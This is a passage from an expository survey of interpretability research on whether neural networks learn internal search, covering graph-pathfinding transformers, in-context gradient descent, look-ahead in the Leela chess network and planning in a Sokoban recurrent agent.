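For longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes at the same time. It stores these partial paths at positions it no longer needs, such as commas, and joins them to the path from the goal. Replacing the stored paths with ones from another tree had no effect when the full path was up to four steps long, almost none at five, and a large effect beyond that. For cases where the climb falls short, the last two layers apply a heuristic. They raise the scores of the current node's children that have children of their own, because a leaf other than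 the goal is a dead end. A single network can therefore combine an exact method with a rough guess, and the length of the path determines how much each matters. The analysis covers only inputs that list the tree's edges from the leaves upwards, though initial checks suggested similar mechanisms for other orders.

Whether the climb counts as search is debatable. Every node in a tree has only one parent, so climbing from the goal involves no choices. Training produced a method that avoids the comparison a search from the root would need. The climb is clearly look-ahead, however, because the network uses later steps of the path to decide the next one.

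In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) found that two-layer transformers learned an even less standard way to produce shortest paths in graphs of up to ten nodes, which can have loops and many possible routes. One network got 99.42% right on new graphs. Cohen and colleagues found no evidence of the usual algorithms, which build up shortest distances step by step. Instead, the first layer seems to place every edge on a kind of map, with well-connected edges close together. The second layer attends to the edges at the current node and at the target, and the network apparently picks the next node by how close these edges are on this map.

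A program that Cohen and colleagues wrote on this principle got 99.32% right. The positions on the map also correlate with the network's activations, which matters because similar accuracy alone would not show that the network uses the same method. If this account is right, the network compares options only one step ahead, like the greedy maze program that measures straight-line distance, but does much better than that program because its distances take the connections into account.

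### Search written out step by step

A network can learn textbook search more easily if it can spread the steps over many outputs. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, prove that a two-layer transformer can learn depth-first search this way. One part of the second layer gives a high score to unvisited neighbours, and another gives a lower score to the node the search came from, so the network moves to an unvisited neighbour if there is one and backtracks otherwise. The proof assumes a ready-made first layer and carefully chosen training examples and starting weights. These assumptions may explain why it does not conflict with the difficulties Saparov and colleagues had in practice.

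Ma and Sojoudi also show that a transformer with *k* layers could check, before each move, whether the goal is within 1 + 2^(*k* − 3) steps, which is 9 steps with six layers and 129 with ten. They constructed the weights by hand, so this shows that a transformer can perform the check, but not that training would teach it to.

*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a transformer can seem to have learned a whole search algorithm when it has learned only part of it. After training on trees with a single level of branches, the transformer's success rate on such trees came arbitrarily close to perfect. On deeper trees, its success rate fell exponentially with depth because it had not learned to backtrack from a node after trying all its children. A second round of training, on trees with two levels, fixed this.

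### Gradient descent inside a forward pass

Gradient descent is itself a way of searching for good numbers, and a trained network can carry it out on the examples in its input. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, gave transformers pairs of inputs *x* and answers *y* that followed a hidden rule *y* = *Wx*, then asked for the answer to a new input. The rule changed every time, so the network could not store it in its weights. With *N* examples and step size η, one step of gradient descent on the squared error changes an estimate of *W* by

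Δ*W* = −(η ÷ *N*) × Σ (*Wxᵢ* − *yᵢ*) *xᵢ*

Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), so the true *W* is 2, and the new input is 3. Starting from *W* = 0 with η = 0.2, the first step gives *W* = 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1, which predicts 3. A second step gives *W* = 1.5, which predicts 4.5, and further steps approach the right answer, 6.

An attention layer can get the same predictions without storing *W*. It weights each example's answer by the product of that example's input and the new input, then adds up the results to get 0.1 × (3 × 2 + 6 × 4) = 3. At the same time, it replaces the answers 2 and 4 with the remaining errors, 1 and 2. The next layer does the same with these errors and adds 0.1 × (3 × 1 + 6 × 2) = 1.5, for a total of 4.5.

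This works exactly if attention is linear, which means it omits the usual step that turns the attention weights into proportions. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear layer and found that its weights matched their construction, apart from a scaling factor. Its predictions also nearly matched those of a gradient step on inputs larger than any in training. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent and matched a variant that also transforms the inputs between steps. Von Oswald and colleagues call such networks mesa-optimisers. The label fits in that the network improves a solution by a definite criterion as it runs, although its objective is only to fit the examples in its input.

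They suspected that language models learn from examples in a prompt in a similar way, but expected their results to explain only part of a complex process. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that a transformer's ability to run gradient descent is weak evidence of what ordinary language models do. The regression networks trained only on lists of examples, while language models train on ordinary text. At the size of Meta's language model LLaMA-7B, the construction would need some weight matrices to be more than 99.99% zeros, but the model's actual matrices have far fewer zeros.

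Shen and colleagues also point out that the order of examples affects language models but not standard gradient descent, which averages over all the examples. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis. However, a language model's positions can copy only from earlier ones, and the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports that under this restriction the construction becomes *online* gradient descent, which takes the examples one at a time and may never settle on the best solution. That version would also depend on order. In further tests on LLaMA-7B, Shen and colleagues found that examples in the prompt and actual gradient descent changed the model's outputs differently. They regard the equivalence as an open hypothesis.

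*In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) gave language models earlier answers together with their scores. The models' new answers shifted towards the high-scoring ones, and their attention weights correlated strongly with the scores. This resembles a standard reinforcement learning method, but the match is exact only under simplifying conditions, and a model that had learned to imitate high-scoring answers could behave the same way. The evidence for gradient descent inside a forward pass therefore remains weak for ordinary language models, though it is good for small networks trained on regression.

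### What a detector should look for

A detector that looks for textbook search, with a list of complete routes and a score for each, would probably miss all the single-pass methods above. The graph networks store sets of reachable vertices, partial paths or positions on a map, and the regression networks store remaining errors. Most of the computation happens at many positions in parallel, as expected in a network that has few consecutive steps but can compute a lot in each. A recurrent network, such as the one that plays Sokoban, can reuse its weights at every step and might learn something closer to textbook search.

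A detector could measure how far information travels per layer. An experimenter could change one edge far from the start and record the first layer at which the activations at the answer's position differ. If the network follows a path one edge per layer, that layer should increase linearly with the edge's distance from the start. If it merges sets, doubling the distance should add only about one layer.

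This would reveal an algorithm that combines steps, even one that never compares alternatives, such as the climb up a tree. To test for a comparison, the experimenter could take a neighbour that the network rejected and replace its activations with those from a graph where it does lead to the goal. If the network now moves to that neighbour, but does not after similar swaps that leave the goal out of reach, the stored information works as an evaluation of that option, even though the network contains no list of routes.

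## Does a chess network look ahead before it moves?

Researchers trained the graph networks in the previous section to study them, mostly on problems that favour search. Leela Chess Zero is the strongest chess engine built around a neural network, and its developers wanted it to win. In normal play, it combines its network with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and runs the network on each position it reaches. Most of the experiments below leave out the tree search, give the network a single position, and record which move it rates highest after one forward pass. A bot that plays this way has reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

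This strength does not show that the network looks ahead. It learned by imitating the results of tree searches guided by an earlier version of Leela. It may have learned to do a similar search itself, or it may have stored the results of many searches as heuristics. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for signs that the network had at least learned to look ahead.

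The network is a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. It keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. To score a move, it uses only the final activations on the square the piece leaves and on the *target square*, where the piece lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would also store information about later moves on the squares involved in those moves. This guess let them avoid much of the decoding, because they needed to know only where a rook would land in a future move, not how the network represents that move.

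### Choosing puzzles and altering them

Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess. Each has a single winning first move and comes with the best line of play for both sides, at least three moves long. A "move" here is one player's turn, so the third move is the solver's second. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then moves a rook to h4 to give checkmate.

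Many of the puzzles were easy to guess, so Jenner and colleagues used a much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters, as a filter. They discarded a puzzle if the weak network gave any of the solver's moves a probability above 10%. Leela also had to give each of the solver's moves at least 50%, because a solved puzzle has a known line to look for, while a failed one could involve many different wrong lines. The weak network had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the third move didn't depend on an uncertain reply. About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%, passed.

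The filter favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece that just moved there.

Activation patching also needs a second, "corrupted" version of each position. A program generated a few hundred candidates per puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square. It kept a candidate only if the change reduced Leela's probability for the original solution to below 10% but hardly reduced the weak network's probability for that move. It also dropped changes that made the position much better for the solver, since these often create an even stronger move. From the remaining candidates, it chose the one that changed the weak network's move probabilities least. The original solution therefore no longer works in the corrupted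 position, but for a reason that the weak network mostly fails to detect.

### Three signs of look-ahead

In the first experiment, Jenner and colleagues copied the activations on one square, in one layer, from the corrupted position into the run on the original. They then measured how far this lowered the log odds of the right move, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the move's probability. The square where the two positions differ mattered most in the early layers, and the target square of the first move mattered most in the late layers. Both results follow from the network's design. Unexpectedly, the target square of the *third* move was very important in the middle layers. Copying the activations on that square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average.

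For comparison, the strongest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, so the third move's target mattered more, on average, than the most influential of the other squares. The table converts the drops into probabilities for a network that initially assigned the right move a 50% or 90% chance.

| Intervention | Drop in log odds | From 50% | From 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
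| Patching the third move's target square | 1.88 | 13% | 58% |
| Patching the strongest other square | 0.55 | 37% | 84% |
| Zeroing one attention entry, in the most affected tenth of puzzles | More than 1.5 | Below 18% | Below 67% |

The last row comes from the second experiment, which tested how information gets from the third move's target square to the first move's, where the network needs it to score the first move. Each layer has 24 *attention heads*, which independently copy information between squares. Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, one for every pair of squares. When Jenner and colleagues patched the heads one at a time, head 12 in layer 12 stood out. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest weight was the one that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's.

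Setting this single entry to zero lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect. The network has about 1.5 million attention entries, so such a large effect from one of them would be hard to explain unless the first move depends on the third. But the effect was smaller in most puzzles, so the network probably has other routes for the same information.

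Jenner and colleagues also found heads whose attention follows the way a piece moves, including 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move puts a rook on h4, the rook heads could compute what the rook attacks from there. To test this, the researchers took puzzles with more than three moves, in which the third move still has consequences to compute, and blocked the information leaving that move's target square in the heads for the piece that would be on it. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

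In the third experiment, a probe used the activations to predict the third move's target square, given the first move's target square. It was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. This baseline shows that the probe did not work out the square entirely by itself, but not that the network uses this information. In episode *38.3* of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Jenner told Filan that removing the probe's direction from the activations often hurt the network's play, but that other changes of similar size did too. The claim that future moves affect the present one therefore rests on the first two experiments.

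The three results were weaker in puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move. In those puzzles, zeroing the special entry in head 12 had less effect than zeroing all the other entries, so the head may have a different function there. Some puzzles showed no effect. Jenner guessed in the interview that some look-ahead always happens but often makes no difference, because heuristics already give the right move.

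None of these experiments required a full account of what the activations mean, but they did require a great deal of chess knowledge, because the experimenters had to know the right line in advance and which square belonged to each move. Someone with the same network who did not know the rules could have patched all 64 squares and found some that mattered, but could not have identified one of them as the square a rook would move to.

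### Longer lines and alternative moves

The experiments followed only the best line, so they could show look-ahead but not search. In a post about the work, also titled *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner describes a possible algorithm that looks ahead without searching. The network could examine one promising line and, if it turned out badly, play some safe move without examining where that move leads.

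*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to longer lines and to positions with two good options. In lines of five moves, patching the target square of the fifth move usually had a noticeable effect. In lines of seven moves, patching the target square of the seventh had a small effect, and a probe for that move did only slightly better than on a random network. The limit therefore seems close to seven moves, four of which are the solver's, including the one it is about to play.

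Cruz also found that head 12 in layer 12 can carry information back to the first move's square from the fifth move's square, and sometimes the seventh's, as well as the third's. The head responded most strongly when the opponent captures on the square the solver has just moved to and the solver's next move lands elsewhere. This held whether the sequence came at the start of the line or two moves later, although some types of puzzle did not fit the pattern. The head also mattered more in lines that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer mattered more in other lines. The network therefore reuses some components for different depths, but does not handle every line with the same mechanism.

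To look for alternative lines, Cruz needed positions in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. The network also had to predict the continuation of each line with fairly high confidence, and the first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares. Only 609 of about four million puzzles met these conditions. Patching the third move's square in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other line. For example, if the network's probability is split between a knight move and a rook move, disrupting the follow-up to the knight move makes the network more likely to play the rook move.

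The probabilities of all moves must add up to 100%, so lowering one move's probability raises the probability of others. The result therefore does not show that the two lines affect each other inside the network, and the activity of head 12 suggests that the lines are processed separately. But search doesn't require the lines to interact. The network is searching if it scores two first moves partly by what would follow each and then prefers the one with the higher score, because it is generating candidates and using an evaluation to choose between them.

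The evidence for it is still limited. The effects were smaller than those for single lines, and each of the four puzzle types Cruz reports had between 36 and 111 examples. Cruz concedes that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. Jenner described a similar but unpublished test to Filan. In a few positions constructed to have two ways to force checkmate, disturbing one left the network's estimated chance of winning high, while disturbing both lowered it. A network that picks the better of two options would behave this way, but the team never found a way to repeat the test on many puzzles.

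In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) decoded a newer Leela network in detail. According to *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), this network also learned by imitating records of tree searches. Lin and colleagues trained replacements for its layers that split the computation into features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each of the network's two most probable moves in a position, they then found the 100 features that most affected the move's probability. The two sets overlapped by only 7% on average, though this was far more than the 0.17% expected by chance. The overlap was below 2% when the network was confident.

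The network seems to assess its main candidate moves in parallel and largely separately, as Cruz's results also suggest. However, separate heuristics for each move would produce the same results, particularly in a network that scores a move from the activations on its start and end squares. Lin and colleagues had to interpret many individual features to follow the reasoning in their examples, and even that much decoding did not show whether the separate computations amount to search.

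### Look-ahead or a long pattern?

The main objection to Jenner and colleagues' conclusion is that a network could have learned patterns that span several moves. A critic made this objection in an online exchange with Jenner, *What is the difference between multi-move pattern recognition and lookahead/search?*, using the puzzle with the knight on g6.

A network might first learn that moving the knight to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, another piece covers g8 and a rook is ready to move to the h-file. It would then learn that the combination fails if Black has a bishop on d2, which can retreat to h6 and block the rook's check, or a knight on g2, which guards h4. Such a network would need to know whether the rook can use h4. Patching h4 would therefore make it answer wrongly, just as in Jenner and colleagues' experiment, even if it never worked out what happens after the knight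 move. The critic concluded that such experiments cannot separate the two explanations even in principle, because both require the same information.

Jenner replied that there is no sharp boundary between learned patterns and search. A network could learn the pattern for exactly these squares, or also for their mirror image on the other side of the board. More generally, it could learn that the pawn on h7 can't safely capture on g6, whichever piece lands there. Generalizing further eventually leads to something like a pure search algorithm. Jenner placed Leela somewhere in the middle because the same attention heads deal with future moves in a wide range of positions. Cruz later found that one head handles several depths, which supports this view. That finding is evidence against a separate stored pattern for every combination, but not against patterns assembled from general parts, such as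 "this bishop can reach that square".

### A test on composed problems

The critic then tried to distinguish the explanations using the network's second output, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. A player who chooses a move because it forces checkmate also knows that the game is won. So if Leela finds the right move by looking ahead to the mate, its estimated chance of winning should be high. If it picks the move only because it suits this kind of position, the estimate may stay moderate.

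The test used problems that people had composed to be hard to guess, which also made them unlike positions from ordinary games. The critic collected 193,704 of them from the website of a German association for chess composition and removed those with unusual rules or faulty solutions. Many of the remaining 54,424 could be won in several ways and were hard only because the solver had to find the fastest. Keeping only the problems with exactly one winning move left 1,895, of which 1,274 were forced mates in fewer than ten moves.

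Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the 1,895 problems. But its estimated chance of winning averaged only about 40% on the problems it solved, and about 30% on those it failed. The estimate did not depend on the mate's length. Leela solved longer mates more often, although people and search programs generally find them harder. When White was far behind in pieces, the estimate fell almost to zero, even on problems Leela solved. The critic concluded that deliberate calculation could not account for much of the network's strength, but accepted that it might occasionally contribute.

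Jenner objected that many of the problems were probably so hard that Leela did not understand them and picked the right first move because it looked natural. A correct answer would then be little evidence of what the network had worked out. Jenner and colleagues had used the weak network to avoid this, since a move it dismisses is unlikely to be a natural-looking guess. The objection fits the critic's own explanation of the results for longer mates, which was that composers of short problems have fewer moves to surprise the solver with, so they tend to make the first move surprising and therefore harder to guess.

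Evidence also suggests that the network's choice of move and its estimate of winning share some look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues repeated the interventions on their own puzzles and measured the estimate of winning. Disabling head 12 in layer 12 lowered its log odds by 0.49 on average, enough to reduce a 50% estimate to 38%. So in positions where the third move influences the choice of move, it also tends to influence the estimate of winning.

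Jenner and colleagues' puzzles show that the network can use future moves, while the composed problems suggest that it often chooses a move without them. Jenner thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and had noticed that the mechanisms appear much less often in random positions. Nobody has measured this systematically, so the share of ordinary moves that depend on look-ahead is unknown.

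### What would separate a pattern from search?

The clearest difference between a network that relies on patterns and one that searches should be in their mistakes. A network that relies on patterns has to learn their exceptions from examples, so it should make mistakes on combinations missing from its training. Suppose its training included bishops blocking checks and the knight sacrifice on g6, but never the two together. It may then play the sacrifice although the bishop on d2 refutes it. A network that searches could follow the line as far as the rook's check, find that the bishop can block it, and reject the sacrifice. Its mistakes should depend mainly on how long the line is and how many replies it has to consider.

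The critic proposed an experiment based on this difference. Researchers would train a network both to choose moves and to predict whether a position contains a forced checkmate. They would remove one tactical idea from the examples for predicting checkmate but leave it in the examples for choosing moves. A network that looks ahead could play through the moves it has learned to choose and detect the mate at the end. A network that relies on patterns should fail to predict the mate, because it would have no example linking this idea to checkmate.

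Jenner expected that even a pattern-based network might pass if the missing idea was narrow, because the two outputs share most of their computation. The experiment would therefore be more informative if researchers removed increasingly broad groups of ideas from the training data, such as all back-row checkmates, and measured where prediction fails. This would require training new networks, since nobody can remove examples from Leela's past training.

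An easier option is to change the game. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) tried this with a different network, which had learned only by imitating moves. The network nearly always followed the rules, even in positions very unlike those in its training. But it was worse than search programs at adapting its strategy to Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row, and to Horde, in which one side has a large crowd of pawns. Against human players on Lichess, however, it played Chess960 almost as well as standard chess. These results fit a network that combines general knowledge of how pieces move with strategy learned for particular kinds of position. They don't show whether it looks ahead, because a network that looks ahead correctly could still misjudge the unfamiliar positions it reaches.

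### Solutions that the last layers discard

The network can also find the right move by looking ahead and still not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined which move Leela would choose if its computation stopped early. They used the *logit lens*, which sets the contributions of all later layers to zero and passes the result to the part of the network that scores moves. This gives a complete set of move probabilities after each layer. The truncated networks played recognisable chess and became stronger as more layers were included, particularly the last few.

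In many puzzles, an intermediate layer preferred the right move but the full network chose a different one. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles*. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They also required the full network to find the rest of the winning line once it was given the first move. In 45.6% of the forgotten puzzles, the line ended in checkmate.

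The network still had the right answer to 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles just before the last step of the last layer, which makes it less likely that one of its many layers had merely produced that answer by luck. The forgotten puzzles also showed the signs of look-ahead. The third move's square had an unusually large effect in the middle layers, and a probe identified that square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Zeroing the special entry in head 12 lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the forgotten puzzles.

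A stricter test used the forgotten puzzles in which patching showed look-ahead and the second-to-last layer still preferred the right move. Zeroing that one entry changed the layer's preference in 29.9% of these puzzles. In those cases, the network needed information about the third move to find the solution it later discarded. In the others, it may have used additional routes or found the move in a simpler way.

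In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line involves a sacrifice, and most of the right first moves that the network discarded are checks or captures. In 68.3% of these puzzles, it played a quiet move instead. Misjudging the result does not explain this, because when Sandmann and colleagues gave the network the positions after both moves, it estimated a higher chance of winning after the right move in 97% of cases.

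Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play, which helps in most games but not in these puzzles. To measure it, they used formulas from an older version of the chess program Stockfish that score properties such as king safety and the threats against each side. The early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats, while later layers gave more weight to safety. They then calculated a change to the activations that would make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, and added it at the second-last layer, just before the layer where most of the right answers disappear. With this change, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

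On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steering led the network to solve 519 puzzles it had previously failed and to fail 129 it had previously solved, which raised its success rate from 88.6% to about 92.4%. Random changes of the same kind helped much less, so the direction matters. But the steering also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it does more than release answers the network had already found. It makes the network play more aggressively, which tends to help on puzzles. The 71.7% is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures, but some of the recovered moves may not depend on look-ahead. Steering the network while also zeroing the entry in head 12 would help to show how many do.

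Lin and colleagues found a similar failure in the newer Leela network. In one position, White could give checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8% and gave a pawn capture a slightly higher one. When they zeroed the feature that detects a pawn in front of White's own king, the probability of the mating move rose to 90.6%, although that pawn has nothing to do with the mate. They traced the low initial probability to features related to defence. This is a single example, but it came from a different method and a different network.

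Leela probably prefers the wrong moves in such positions because they were too rare in training to correct a preference that usually works. The training objective was not at fault. Sandmann and colleagues ran the tree search from Leela's training on the forgotten puzzles and found that, on average, it would have trained the network to put 93.1% of its probability on the right move.

Forgotten puzzles make look-ahead harder to detect from behaviour, because a test that scores only the final move would count all 8,648 as failures to find the solution. Even when look-ahead is found inside the network, the move may not follow from it. To learn why the final move differed from the solution, Sandmann and colleagues had to go beyond the structure of the computation and measure preferences using chess concepts that people had already defined.

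## Does a Sokoban network plan, and can its method be read from its weights?

The chess experiments found look-ahead but could not establish whether the network compares alternatives. Researchers have learned more from a much smaller network that plays Sokoban, because they could trace parts of its method to its weights.

In Sokoban, the player walks on a grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond is free, but the player can't pull boxes. A box in a corner therefore stays there, and a box on the wrong target may block the way for the others. Always pushing the nearest box to the nearest target can make a level unsolvable long before the player gets stuck. Solving Sokoban levels of any size is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the level.

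### The network and its use of extra time

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a recurrent network on 900,000 levels, each with four boxes on a ten-by-ten grid. The network's memory is laid out like the board, and each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square. One of these numbers, taken across all the squares, is called a *channel*, so the network has 96 channels. A layer updates a square's numbers mostly by combining numbers from that square and its eight neighbours, using 3 × 3 grids of weights called *kernels*, which are the same everywhere on the board. The three layers run three times before each move, and the memory carries over to the next move.

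The training was model-free. The network received a reward for pushing boxes onto targets and for finishing the level, and a small penalty for every step, but no model of the game and no search procedure.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by its effects, expecting a planner to cope with new situations, learn from little data and do better with more time. Their network solved 99% of new levels, compared with 96% for a large non-recurrent network and 84% for one designed to simulate future moves. After training on only 10,000 levels, it did 6.5 points worse on new levels than on familiar ones, while the gap for a smaller version was 33.5 points. The larger network's performance fell by only 3.5% when levels had seven boxes instead of four.

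To test whether extra time helps the agent, they made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level, which raised the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of the network and measured a gain of 4.7% from six such steps. In the levels that the agent solved only with these extra steps, it otherwise pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early. Extra time therefore seems to prevent greedy moves that later stop the agent from solving the level.

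As with the maze networks, however, a gain from extra time does not show that the network compares routes.

### Decoding the plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside a network of the same design. They counted the network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them. They guessed that it would store its plan square by square. One probe predicted whether a box would later leave a given square and, if so, in which direction the next box to leave would go. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square.

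Each probe received only the 32 activations for that square in one layer. It did far better than a probe that received the board itself, so the network had already computed much of the answer. Adding the activations of the eight neighbouring squares hardly helped, which suggests that the network stores the plan for a square at that square.

The predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn over the board. These routes became more accurate over 15 extra rounds of computation before the first move. In individual levels, several routes grew at once, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and longer routes replaced some that ran into an obstacle. Bush and colleagues concluded that the network's method resembles a parallel *bidirectional*, or two-ended, search. But they based this conclusion on examples they inspected by eye.

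They had stronger evidence that the network acts on its plan. They built levels in which either the agent or a box could take a short or a long route, and the network normally chose the short one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations along the short route, and its direction for the long route's first step to the activations where that route begins. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size.

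| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe directions | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe directions | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random directions often worked too, so disruption alone may explain part of the effect on boxes in layer 1, but it can't explain the results in layer 3. The 200 levels of each kind were all simple, and they were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs.

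Taufeeque and colleagues ran similar tests on hard levels from the standard collection. Their probe predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. Their attempts to change the direction of a box's next push succeeded in 49.3% of cases. Many of the others failed where the new direction would have trapped the box. The rate rose to 82.5% when success with any of the three other directions counted. The same test on the agent's own route succeeded in only 20.7% of cases, so the plan for the boxes seems to determine most of what the agent does.

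The agent also often walks in a circle before touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Most of these loops start in the first five steps of a level. During a loop, the decoded plan's accuracy score improved by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 points at similar times outside loops. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early loops. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced a loop with an equal number of waiting steps, the agent then made the same moves as before for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. The loops therefore mostly give the network time to compute, though someone watching only the moves would probably count them as mistakes.

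Even so, the 2024 study concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. A probe for the value of a plan had failed, and the study found no sign that the network held several plans at once. The time the network needed for a level also did not correlate with how many positions a standard search program had to examine.

### Reading the algorithm from the weights

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues examined the weights and came to a different conclusion in *Interpreting learned search* (2025), a version of which later appeared as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2026). They inspected all 96 channels by hand and identified 59 as *path channels*, which store directions of movement. For example, a high activation on a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Twenty path channels concern boxes, ten concern the agent, and 29 combine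 several directions.

By following the kernels that connect these channels, they worked out how the network builds a path:

1. **Starting.** Some kernels detect boxes and targets. They activate path channels in the directions in which a box could leave its square, and on squares from which a box could reach a target.
2. **Extending.** Other kernels copy the activation to the next square in the same direction, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Weaker kernels add turns, so paths tend to go straight until something stops them.
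3. **Stopping.** Walls, targets and boxes contribute negative values, which keep a path from running past them.
4. **Pruning.** If a path ends at an obstacle, the extension kernels carry the negative value back along it. This weakens the path and lets another branch grow.
5. **Choosing.** Where paths in different directions compete on the same square, their channels suppress each other until only the strongest is left.

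The extension kernels encode where a box ends up after a push, so Taufeeque and colleagues compare them to a *transition model*, the world model of a search program.

The agent's path channels copy the chosen box paths and add a path from the agent to the box. Four more channels identify the next move, and another four spread it across the board for the final layers to read.

Some path channels hold moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. Suppose one box will cross a square going right and another will cross it later going down. The network keeps "down" in a long-term channel until the first box has passed, then transfers it to a short-term channel. Otherwise the two directions would suppress each other.

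### A small grid worked by hand

The following part of a level shows how the steps fit together. There is also floor above and to the left, so the agent can get behind the box.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | box | floor | floor | wall |
| **2** | floor | wall | wall | wall |
| **1** | floor | floor | target | wall |

The box can go right, into a dead end at C3, or down to A1 and then right to the target at C1. This example uses invented weights because the real kernels have many more. Each square passes on 0.8 of its activation, and a push into a wall contributes −2. To keep the arithmetic short, positive values spread only to squares that are still at zero, and each negative value travels back only once.

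| Round | "Right" at A3, B3, C3 | "Down" at A3, A2, then "right" at A1, B1 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| 1 | 1, 0.8, 0 | 1, 0.8, 0.8, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 0.8, −1.36 | 1, 0.8, 0.8, 1 |
| 3 | 1, −0.29, −1.36 | 1, 0.8, 0.8, 1 |
| 4 | 0.77, −0.29, −1.36 | 1, 0.8, 0.8, 1 |

At the start, the box activates both directions at A3. The target activates "right" at B1, because a push to the right from there would put a box on the target. After one round, the paths from the box and the target meet, completing the good route. Extending the path from the box alone would have taken three rounds.

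The other path reaches C3 in round two with a value of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, but the wall subtracts 2 and leaves −1.36. In round three, 0.8 times this value goes back to B3, which falls to −0.29. In round four, "right" at A3 falls to 0.77.

The two directions at A3 now compete. If each subtracts half of the other's value from its own, "down" falls from 1 to 0.62 and "right" from 0.77 to 0.27. The next subtraction takes "right" below zero, so the box moves down. In the real network, each direction also reinforces itself, which keeps the winning direction's value high.

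In the example, the alternatives are partial paths, and the only evaluation of them is the strength of their activations. The network never stores two complete plans with a score for each, so a probe that looks for a single value for a whole plan could easily miss this evaluation. That may be why the probe in the 2024 study failed.

### Testing the explanation

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the pruning step on a 20 × 20 level in which a path from the target ran into a wall, shrank back and continued along another branch. When they made the negative values near that wall positive, the path no longer shrank back, and the network planned a route straight through the wall. They made the same change in 512 levels, at places where a path was shrinking back beside a negative value. This stopped the path from shrinking back in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels but only 48.9% in short-term ones,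 where negative values also serve other purposes, such as competition. They tested the competition step on a level with two equally good routes. When they set the kernels between "down" and "right" to zero, both routes stayed active.

Another test measured how much the network relies on the memory in its channels. The experimenters replaced the state of some channels with the state they would have if the network had just started and processed only one board. This erases anything stored earlier but leaves the current calculation intact.

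| Channels without longer memory | Drop in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

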